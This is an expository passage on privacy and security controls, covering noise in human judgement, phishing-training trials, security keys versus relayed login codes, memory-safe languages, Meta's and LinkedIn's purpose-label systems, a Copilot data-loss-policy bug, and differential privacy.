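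The evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite work showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### Noise

A sum of zeros and ones can match a psychiatrist partly because it always gives the same result for the same case. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that formulas with randomly chosen weights could predict better than experts, as long as each weight had the right sign. Such formulas contain hardly any knowledge about the cases, and their main advantage is consistency.

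*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes bias, which is error that leans the same way each time, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, whether between two people or in one person on different days. Kahneman and his colleagues had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Nobody had noticed, because in ordinary work only one underwriter sees each case. Most privacy decisions are also made by one person, so two data protection officers in the same organisation could give opposite answers for years without anyone noticing.

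The average squared error of a set of judgements equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose privacy reviewers score the risk of projects out of 100, and their scores are 10 points too low on average, with a noise of 20. Their average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. A checklist that is always exactly 15 points too low has an average squared error of 225, so it is more accurate than the reviewers despite being more biased. If it were always 25 points too low, its average squared error would be 625, and the reviewers would be more accurate.

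That sum counts all errors as separate accidents, which is risky in security. A reviewer's lapses are scattered, but a gap in a checklist produces the same error in every case of a given kind, so an attacker who finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend improving human judgement through what they call decision hygiene, rather than replacing people with formulas everywhere. Decision hygiene includes breaking a judgement into parts and having several people assess a case before they discuss it. Averaging four independent judgements halves the noise but does not reduce a bias that all four people share. Four reviewers who had never heard of hidden rows would therefore still have cleared the Afghan file, and more consistently than a single reviewer.

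### Who has to judge, and when

The regress argument is sound, but people often infer too much from it. It shows that somebody must at some point see that a rule fits without being told so by another rule. It doesn't settle who must do this, how often or how far in advance. The engineer who decided that 100 rows was a fair sign of a bulk disclosure made one such judgement, and the filter can then apply it to a million emails. Kant's argument doesn't require the person sending each email to make that judgement again.

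Hart's argument gives a stronger reason for using judgement at the moment of use, because designers cannot settle cases they have not imagined. How much judgement is needed then depends on how often such cases come up, which may be a few times a year in a payroll office and every afternoon on a team improvising an evacuation. Even when they are frequent, the person who notices a strange case need not decide it, since a system can let staff stop and refer it to somebody with more time and knowledge. But staff still have to notice that the case is strange, and applying a rule such as "refer anything unusual" itself takes judgement.

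The evidence on prediction is also limited to forecasts that someone can later mark right or wrong, and many questions about data are not of that kind. Whether an employer should see a diagnosis depends on norms and purposes, so records of past outcomes can't settle it. Judging whether a login is fraudulent is much closer to parole prediction, because there are many similar cases and the answer eventually becomes fairly clear. In cases like this, a formula should usually be given more weight than a person's judgement.

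For many disclosures, nobody ever learns the outcome, which is a problem for both formulas and human judgement. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn. A privacy officer who approves a transfer may hear nothing for years, even if it harmed someone. Without feedback, there is no table of past outcomes to consult and little reason to think that the officer's instincts have improved with practice.

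Overrides bring formulas and people into direct conflict. Somebody has to be able to say that a rule does not fit, but the bail study suggests that most people who say so are wrong. One compromise is to let any employee stop a disclosure that the system would allow, but to require a second person with a good record on such decisions before releasing anything it has blocked. This is because an organisation can usually send a file later but can hardly ever get one back. It is a sensible default for a payroll office, but when an ambulance crew is waiting to hear about a patient's allergies, the delay could do more harm than the disclosure. The organisation would need to plan for such emergencies in advance.

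## Controls that block a mistake or its consequences

Some technical safeguards work even when the person using them has made the wrong choice. Engineers call a design a *forcing function* if it makes a wrong action impossible or stops it from taking effect. For example, a microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door. Such safeguards are a good reason to prioritise engineering over users' understanding.

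Phishing allows an unusually direct comparison of staff training and technical safeguards. In a phishing attack, the attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password or get harmful software onto a computer. Many organisations train staff to recognise these messages, and researchers have tested the training in large trials. Organisations can also issue login devices that protect people who fail to recognise a phishing message.

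### How a fake login page defeats a one-time code

Many organisations ask employees for a one-time code as well as a password, so an attacker who has only a stolen password cannot log in. Typically, an app on the employee's phone calculates a new six-digit code every thirty seconds.

Attackers get round this by passing the code on while it is still valid. The employee follows a link to a copy of the company's login page and types in a username and password. The fake page forwards them at once to the attacker, who enters them on the real page. When the real page asks for a code, the fake page does too. The employee types in the code from the phone, and the attacker enters it on the real page before it expires and is logged in as the employee.

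The code is not tied to the page where the employee typed it, so it works just as well for the attacker. The only remaining protection is that the employee may notice the wrong web address.

### How a security key ties a login to one site

A security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Keys that follow the FIDO2 standard replace the typed code with a digital signature. When the employee registers a key with a site, it creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. The private number stays inside the key. The site stores the public number, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

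At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the page it has loaded, and the key signs the two together once the employee touches it. The site accepts the signature only if it matches the public number, the challenge and the site's own address.

Signing in with a security key fails on a fake page. The browser gives the key the fake page's address, and the key holds no private number for that address, so it cannot sign. Even if it did produce a signature, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Relaying the sign-in to the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser supplies the address and the fake page cannot change it.

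In James Reason's terms, the employee has made a mistake rather than a slip, because they meant to log in but wrongly believed that the page was genuine. The key prevents harm even though the employee still holds that belief.

### Cloudflare and Twilio

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the staff login page that another company, Okta, runs for Cloudflare. The attackers had registered the fake page's address less than forty minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. According to Cloudflare (2022), three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried these correct passwords on the real page but could not get in, because every Cloudflare application also required a security key.

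Twilio, which sends text messages and login codes on behalf of other companies, fared worse. Its *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of similar texts to current and former employees in mid-July. Some employees entered their credentials, and the attackers used them to open internal tools and reach the data of 209 business customers. They also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio noticed the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers in its systems on 9 August. It later gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees.

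Comparing the two companies can't isolate the effect of the security keys, because they differed in other ways too. Twilio has not said how many employees entered their credentials, or exactly which second factor they were using. The same attackers had probably got into Twilio in June, by persuading an employee to give up credentials over the phone. Cloudflare sells several of the products that it credits in its account. According to SecurityWeek, the campaign hit more than 130 organisations. These two are well known partly because their outcomes contrast, so a fair comparison would need to include the others.

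Cloudflare's login records are better evidence that security keys work than the contrast with Twilio, because they show that attackers with three correct passwords failed at the step that required a key. The fake page could also have collected typed codes if Cloudflare had used them.

Cloudflare's employees also helped by reporting the texts, and the first employee did so within about a minute. Two minutes later the security team had confirmed that the fake page was blocked on company devices, and six minutes after that it warned all staff. Cloudflare encourages people to report anything odd, although more than 90% of reports turn out to be harmless, and it did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. It reasons that people who expect punishment will hide their errors. That is plausible, though a single incident cannot show how much this culture contributed.

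The keys would have stopped these logins even without any reports. But the fake page had a later stage that downloaded AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Through it, an attacker could have worked from the employee's own machine, perhaps after the employee had logged in properly, and a key would not prevent this. Nobody at Cloudflare reached that stage, and the company says other software would have blocked the installation. Quick reports reduce the number of people who might reach such a stage.

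### The San Diego trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation. The organisation sent every employee a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

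Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups. One group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four saw a training page with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, presented as either plain text or an interactive exercise.

On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked in an email asking them to reset their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked in one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

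More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who left it unfinished, but they may already have been more careful people. Employees who finished the plain pages did no better than those who did not, which counts somewhat against that explanation. However, an exercise took more effort to finish than a page, so the employees who finished one may have been more careful than those who finished a page.

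All employees, including those in the untrained group, had to take a yearly security course. How recently they had taken it made no detectable difference to whether they failed. The error page may have alerted some people in the untrained group that something was wrong, which would make the training look slightly less useful than it was.

Lowering each person's chance of falling for an attacker's email by 1.7 percentage points has little effect on a mass attack, because the attacker may need only one success. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of falling for an email, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker who writes to 100 people, each with a 10% chance of falling for the email, has a 99.997% chance of fooling at least one. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the attacker's chance is still 99.98%. The reduction matters more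 when an attacker is after one particular person, or when each stolen account does separate harm.

Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money on technical measures instead. UC San Diego's public summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, lists these as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct site. The summary omits that the researchers recommended *hardware* authentication. This matters because two-factor authentication also includes typed codes, which the attackers of 2022 knew how to relay.

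### Why phishing studies disagree

An earlier trial found that training increased dangerous responses to phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with the training page took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

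One possible reason is that some people thought the company had just blocked a real attack. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

Results also depend on what researchers count as a failure. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three emails to each of 4,554 employees and recorded both clicks and entered passwords. Among people who had already failed once, training made no significant difference to clicks, but it reduced the share who went on to enter a password every time, from 7.9% without training (about ten people) to 0.7% with it (about one person).

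A short email worked about as well as the training. It warned people that another failure would mean compulsory training. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder, since few people read the training material and interviewees found little new in it. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting phishing had no observable benefit.

In both of these trials, employees could at first ignore the training page. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested compulsory training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Each employee later received one fake email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained. Chance could easily explain the difference.

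But the firm could leave only 462 people untrained, because its regulators expected annual training. With so few, the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial is good evidence only against a large effect and could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Rozema and Davis (2025) said in an earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full paper, the reporting rates were 9.9% and 8.9%, and the difference was not significant.

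The most favourable recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

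Compulsory training may well have caused some of that fall. But the mix of emails changed during the year, and failure rates for the 31 emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a run of less convincing emails could have produced a similar fall. The researchers also report that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. But employees failed about 5% of the emails on average, and someone with that failure rate who had learned nothing would still have about a 77% chance of passing the next five. Even if training did halve the rate to 4.2%, an email sent to 100 people would still have a 98.6% chance of deceiving at least one of them.

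Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied what employees did after clicking on a fake phishing email, using records of 17 fake phishing campaigns at a large university. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers attribute the rest, between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, to the combined effect of the click and the training page that followed it, which made another click more likely.

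Pages that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious emails almost removed this effect. This means only that the best pages did little harm. Everyone who clicked saw a page of some kind, so the records cannot show what would have happened without one.

The trials with a randomly assigned untrained group deserve the most weight, and none of them found that training greatly reduced clicks on phishing links. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because nobody gains understanding in Alison Hills's sense, the ability to draw the right conclusion in a new case, from ten seconds on a web page. Longer teaching might do better, though the interviews in the 2024 trial suggest a limit. If people fall for phishing mainly because they are busy and not paying attention, even those who understand it will sometimes fall for it.

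### Warnings and reports

Some measures help people at the moment they have to decide. In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues also put a warning at the top of some of the fake emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while a group of about the same size that saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times, almost two-thirds fewer. Longer warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better.

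Warnings would probably help less in ordinary use. The company put them only on its own fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a test. Real filters also flag harmless messages, and people who see many false warnings tend to stop reading warnings.

Employees are also more useful for raising the alarm than for keeping attackers out, because one report may be enough to expose a mass phishing email, while keeping the attackers out requires every recipient to avoid being fooled. Lain and colleagues found that about a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and that employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Software sorted most of the reports, which left the company's IT staff with roughly three every two days. In the last five months of that period, the reports would have exposed 252 large, real phishing campaigns soon after they began.

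Reports do not always come in time. Rozema and Davis had the times of the first report and the first click for 17 fake emails, and the report came first for nine of them. For those nine, the lead was typically about half an hour, so a security team would need largely automatic tools to use it. A login key helps most when people receive the email first, before colleagues can warn them.

### Removing errors from software

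Software engineers also use controls to block their own errors. In older programming languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. Experts still make mistakes in doing this, even though they have known about the risk for decades.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that researchers disclosed in 2014, shows how a programming error can expose personal data. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords. Attackers used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

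A *memory-safe* language, such as Rust or Java, prevents this kind of error without relying on programmers to remember to check. Either the language's tools reject the faulty program before it runs, or the program stops when it tries to reach beyond its own memory.

Google's experience with the Android phone system is the best-known evidence that memory-safe programming languages prevent vulnerabilities at scale. In 2019, memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities. Google began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, and *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that it has since dropped below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the decline in share over those years was not simply due to other flaws becoming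 more common.

Google also estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. The comparison favours Rust because people have had longer to find the flaws in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks in sections marked *unsafe*, because certain tasks require it. Those sections still need a reviewer who understands memory safety.

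Safe defaults are a milder control, because the user can still choose the risky option, but only deliberately. Since April 2023, for example, Amazon's cloud storage service has blocked public access to new storage areas unless the customer changes the setting. Before that, customers had repeatedly exposed personal data by misconfiguring their storage.

Defaults can also make some phishing training unnecessary. Three of the eight emails in Lain and colleagues' 2021 trial tried to persuade employees to enable macros, small programs inside office documents. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as they moved to other types of file that were not yet blocked.

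### The hierarchy of intervention effectiveness

Safety engineers have long ranked remedies by how little they depend on people. In workplaces, the first choice is to remove the hazard, and the last is protective clothing. Patient-safety specialists rank remedies for errors in a similar way, often called the *hierarchy of intervention effectiveness*. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, published a version in 1999 that puts forcing functions first, followed by automation, standard procedures, checklists and double checks, rules and policies, and finally training.

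To stop nurses from injecting liquid food into a vein, a hospital could teach them to trace each tube before using it. It could also use a forcing function, such as feeding tubes with connectors that do not fit an intravenous line.

There is little evidence for the ranking as a whole. It is based on engineering experience and general knowledge of human memory and attention, and few researchers have tested a high-ranked remedy against a low-ranked one for the same error. In 2018, Elisa Liberati and colleagues, who studied safety projects in British hospitals, questioned whether healthcare could simply borrow such a ranking from industry. A remedy's rank also doesn't reflect its cost or the quality of its design.

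A hospital trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010 shows that a forcing function can be both effective and dangerous. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take a certain antibiotic. When doctors in one group tried to prescribe the two together, a computer alert almost completely blocked the order. They gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% of similar cases in a group without the block. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

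The phishing evidence fits the ranking fairly well. Training reduced failures by a couple of percentage points, warnings cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and security keys stopped every login that attackers attempted at Cloudflare. These results come from different organisations and measure different things, so they support the ranking's order but do not show how much more effective one approach is than another.

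### Unforeseen errors and lost keys

All these safeguards work only if someone defines the error in advance. For a security key, the error is a login at any address other than the one where the employee registered the key. For a memory-safe language, it is any attempt to access memory outside what was set aside for a task. Both definitions are exact and cover almost no legitimate activity, so designers can block everything that meets them.

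The Afghan email of February 2022 did not meet any such definition, because a genuine official sent it from a genuine account to the intended person. A key also does not affect what employees do with records after they log in properly. Organisations have to control that through access permissions and rules about what the data may be used for.

Exceptions also make security depend on users' judgement again. If a login page accepts a typed code from anyone who has left their key at home, an attacker can use a fake page to collect the code, and the key gives little protection. Older applications that don't work with keys create a similar gap, although Cloudflare says its own software allowed it to require keys for those too.

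Account recovery is the hardest exception to remove. People lose keys, break phones and forget passwords, and somebody has to decide whether the person asking for a replacement is the employee. In a 2025 lawsuit, the American household goods company Clorox alleged that an attacker telephoned its help desk in 2023 and asked for new credentials, and that staff at Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk, reset the caller's password and second factor without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

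An organisation can give each employee two keys so that help-desk staff less often have to decide whether to restore access after a key is lost. It can make those decisions safer by requiring a visit in person or a video call with a manager. Stricter checks can cause delays, though, and a doctor who loses a key at night may need a patient's record before any manager is awake. Someone has to decide beforehand how much delay is acceptable, and help-desk staff have to recognise cases that the procedure does not cover. They are still better placed to detect deception than an employee opening an email between meetings, because they know that impostors will call and can hang up and ring back on a number they already hold.

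## Controls that restrict the use and disclosure of data

Once people have logged in, an organisation still has to control what they use the data for. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then also used them to help advertisers reach those people. In 2022 it paid $150 million to settle a US government case over this. The misuse did not require a break-in, and the advertising software probably had permission to read all the details it used.

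Under the European legal principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Some of the largest companies now enforce this principle with software that labels data and blocks uses the labels don't allow. A separate technique, *differential privacy*, limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person.

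### Permissions and purposes

Most systems protect a dataset with a list of the people and programs that may open it, but the list does not record what they may use it for. To restrict use with such lists, a company has to keep a separate dataset for each purpose or write a check into every program that handles the data. Meta relied on both methods and found that they did not scale (Meta, 2024). The checks needed constant audits because programmers kept changing the code around them. When a program copied data, somebody also had to make sure that the same restrictions applied to the copy.

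In a 2021 internal document that leaked the following year, Facebook's advertising engineers wrote that they lacked adequate "control and explainability" over how their systems used data (TechRadar, *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*). They therefore could not confidently promise that the company would keep particular data from being used for a particular purpose. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, reported that the engineers compared user data to ink that nobody can get back into its bottle once it has been poured into a lake.

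Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, argued that Facebook is probably in breach of European law because it fails to track how it uses people's data. A Facebook spokesperson, quoted by KnowTechie, replied that the document left out the company's existing controls and so did not demonstrate non-compliance. That is a fair point, since a planning document can be expected to focus on what is missing. But the spokesperson did not dispute what the engineers had said about promises, and a company that doesn't know where its data has gone cannot reliably keep a promise about the purposes the data will be used for.

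### One request through Policy Zones

Meta's Policy Zones system attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. Meta (2025) illustrates the system with a program that counts how many messages each user sends per day. The program needs records about the messages, such as delivery times, but not their contents.

An engineer first attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the software that logs these records. A central file lists the purposes for which programs may use data with that label. The records then pass through a queue into the company's data warehouse, and at each step the system checks that the place receiving them has the same label.

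Next, an analyst writes a query that reads the records and saves daily totals in a new table. Before the query runs, software identifies from the query's text which tables it will read and write to. A checking service then checks whether the label allows the query's declared purpose and whether the new table has the same label. If the query passes, the service issues a signed token, which the warehouse checks before opening the records. If the query fails, the system blocks it.

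The table of totals now carries the label, so anyone who builds something from it will face the same checks. A spam filter trained on the records also inherits the label. In general, the restrictions on a result must be at least as strict as those on the data that went into it. The system enforces the messaging rules even if an analyst has never heard of them.

Switching on such a system takes a long time. Meta first runs a new rule in a mode that records violations without blocking them, because a sudden block could break programs that other teams depend on. Engineers then review the recorded violations. They extend the label to the destination if the use is allowed, cut off the flow if it isn't, or declare that the flow carries no restricted data. A complicated rule may need hundreds or thousands of engineers. Meta's software cannot yet follow the data flows in some programs, so Meta still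 keeps the data for these apart in the old way.

### Two answers to the same query

LinkedIn's system, Data Guard, usually lets a query run but hides the parts of the data that its purpose doesn't allow. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a member who lets LinkedIn use her employer's name but not her education for advertising, and her education but not her employer's name for job recommendations. When the advertising program queries her profile, it receives "acme corp" and a blank for her degree. The jobs program sends the same query and receives her degree and a blank for her employer.

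Each program runs under an account with an assigned purpose. The system sends the program's queries to a version of the table prepared for that purpose, with the members' own settings applied. The programmer does not have to write a check or remember that one is needed.

LinkedIn uses Data Guard to enforce more than 110 policies for more than 50 purposes. Data Guard protects over 20,000 table accesses a day, and in case studies of some important programs it added an average of 13.2% to computing time. Meta's system is much larger and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day.

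These figures show that such controls can run at the scale of a very large company, which was in doubt in 2021, but not how much misuse they prevent. Neither company has published how often its labels are wrong or how often a forbidden use gets through, and both accounts come from the engineers who built the systems. At Cloudflare, by contrast, login records showed that attackers with correct passwords failed to get past the security key check. The closest equivalent for these data controls would be a test in which someone deliberately tried to misuse labelled data and reported how often they succeeded.

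### What people decide before the software runs

People have to supply both the purpose and the label that the software compares. LinkedIn's purposes include advertising, jobs, security and business analytics. In 2013 the European Union's data protection regulators warned that "marketing purposes" and "IT-security purposes" are usually too vague to count as specific without more detail. Broader purposes rule out fewer uses, so a company whose only purpose was "improving our services" could pass every check without restricting how it used data.

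The purpose is also only a declaration. If an engineer ran an advertising experiment from an account meant for business analytics, Data Guard would apply the analytics policies. LinkedIn monitors its logs for programs that bypass the system, but this one would not have bypassed it, so someone would have to check what the experiment was for.

Labels depend on people knowing what their data contains. At LinkedIn, the teams that produce the data assign the labels. Meta uses machine learning and manual code inspection to find data that needs a label. It says that engineers at first struggled to label their data properly and left errors for others to clean up. Meta has millions of datasets, so if one in a thousand had the wrong label, thousands would be under the wrong rules.

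The Data Guard paper describes a column that holds members' education and prints the code that is supposed to hide it from advertisers when a member has not agreed to share it. The code instead checks whether the member has agreed to the use of their *gender*. This is almost certainly a mistake in the paper rather than a fault in LinkedIn's system. But software would run that code without reporting an error, and if a member had refused to share her education but agreed to the use of her gender, advertisers would see her education.

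Translating the law into code is harder still. Under the GDPR, whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for people. This test is a standard in H. L. A. Hart's sense, but code has to be written as explicit conditions. *Privacy by Design* (2025) notes that such laws are deliberately abstract and that turning them into requirements for a particular system takes legal knowledge. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists translating privacy restrictions into code first among the system's challenges.

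Companies usually divide this work between lawyers, who know what the law requires, and developers, who know what the program does. Tran, Acar and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators about how requirements pass between them, because developers often fail to fulfil requirements even when experts have explained them. This could happen, for example, when a lawyer asks for an account to be deleted, meaning every copy of the data, and a developer reasonably thinks the job is done once the account no longer appears on the site.

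Giving developers access to a privacy expert does not necessarily make their code comply with the GDPR. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 professional developers five hours to complete three programming tasks designed around the regulation. Some received a reminder about privacy, and others could consult a privacy expert. Most of the solutions still failed to comply. The developers worked alone on unfamiliar code, so they may have done worse than they would at work, but those with access to the expert also had an unusually clear chance to ask for help.

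LinkedIn's engineers say that teams no longer need specialised privacy knowledge, and that work which used to take weeks now takes two or three days. Supporters of the safeguards-first position want this result. LinkedIn also says that it keeps policies simple so that software engineers and product managers can write them without policy expertise. Colleagues review each policy as they would review code. This could work well if the reviewers know the law, but reviewers who are also engineers without that expertise may check only that the policy does what its author intended.

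Meta's first policy language could express complicated conditions, but engineers could not work out why the system had blocked them. Meta replaced it with plain labels, which are easier to follow because they leave more of the judgement to a separate process for exceptions. That process handles the difficult cases and can include review by human experts.

### When a label stops working

Most organisations cannot build a system like Meta's, so they buy something simpler. In Microsoft's office software, a file or email can carry a *sensitivity label* such as "Confidential". A *data loss prevention* policy sets what the software does with labelled material, for example whether it blocks an email to an outside address. The UK Ministry of Defence has added such tools since the Afghan breach. They suit that sort of error because a spreadsheet keeps its label even when someone has hidden rows in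 it.

Such a policy can also keep labelled material away from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In early 2026 that control failed, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. In a notice to customers, Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" (quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026).

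Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January, though it is unclear whether that was when it began or when customers first reported it. According to The Stack, Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February, but on 19 February was still waiting for it to reach some customers. The public was largely unaware of the fault until the news site BleepingComputer reported it, two weeks after Microsoft's alert. In the alert, Microsoft had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which did not make clear that a security policy had failed.

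Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because users had written the emails themselves. The known harm seems small, although Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether any data had left customers' organisations. But customers had set up the policy to keep this material out of an AI tool, and it failed to do so for two of the most obvious folders.

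A specialist in this software wrote the *Office 365 for IT Pros* article, and he had not noticed the failure either, although it affected his own organisation. Failures of this kind are easy to miss. When a filter wrongly lets an email through to Copilot, the user gets a helpful summary and has no reason to complain, whereas a sender whose email is wrongly blocked complains within minutes.

The specialist tested the policy by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. When the policy works, Copilot replies that it has found a reference but cannot disclose the contents. An organisation could run this test automatically every morning and learn of a failure within a day rather than from the news. Someone would still have to think of testing the Sent Items folder, which Microsoft apparently had not done.

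By design, the policy also did not cover Office files in every place where people store them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) describes the extension that closed this gap, which Microsoft announced on 19 February. Before the extension, a correct label did not protect a file from Copilot if the file was stored somewhere the policy did not cover.

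### Inherited labels

Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest sensitivity label among their sources, much as tables inherit labels at Meta. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this with a fictional company acquisition. Copilot turned a highly confidential conversation into a Word report, which automatically received the label "Highly Confidential". Kusenberg points out that the label is based only on where the information came from, not on an assessment of what the report contains.

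Inherited labels can be too strict. A notice about canteen opening hours is labelled highly confidential if Copilot took the hours from a highly confidential file. Engineers call this *label creep*. If it goes on long enough, nearly everything has the strictest label and staff stop taking that label seriously.

Giving combined data the highest label among its parts can also leave that label too weak, which is harder to notice. The Afghan data became more sensitive as the ministry combined its parts. Lists of names, addresses and past employers may each deserve a low label, but the Taliban could use the combined table to learn whom to look for and where. The rule can't give the combined table a higher label than the highest among its parts, so a person has to notice that the combination is more dangerous.

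To limit label creep, an organisation has to decide when a label can be removed. The number of messages that one user sent yesterday is clearly personal data, whereas the number sent in all of Brazil reveals almost nothing about anyone. Meta's rules for removing labels vary, but they can rely on routine expert review or on a transformation such as differential privacy, which replaces a reviewer's opinion that a statistic is harmless with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect it.

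### The definition of differential privacy

A statistic can reveal private information about a person even if it leaves out names. Suppose a hospital publishes a monthly count of how many people in a 40-person department take antidepressants. In March the count is six. In April one person joins, nobody else's treatment changes, and the count is seven. Anyone who knows these facts can work out that the new colleague takes antidepressants.

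The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to prevent such inferences. The method adds random noise to a result before publication. Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one person's record changed. Let *M* be the procedure that calculates the result and adds the noise, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

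Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

Differential privacy ensures that changing one person's record can make any published result only slightly more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the likelihood can change, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that this limit fails, and is 0 in the simplest case.

The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. One person can change the count by at most one. If the true count is seven rather than six, the curve shifts by one, and the probability of publishing any given figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The published figure is off by 1/ε on average, which is one person when ε = 1 and ten people when ε = 0.1. An error of ten would be trivial in a national total but would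 make the department's figure useless.

The definition also limits how much an observer can learn. Suppose an observer believes, before seeing the count, that there is a probability *p* that the new colleague takes antidepressants. The odds are *p* to (1 − *p*), and by Bayes' theorem the published count can multiply them by at most e^ε. The observer's new belief is therefore at most

*p* · e^ε / (1 − *p* + *p* · e^ε)

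If the observer's belief starts at 1% and ε = 1, the odds rise from 1:99 to at most 2.72:99, which is a belief of at most 2.7%. If ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the belief can reach 97%. Both procedures satisfy the definition of differential privacy, so an organisation that used the second could truthfully say that its statistics were differentially private.

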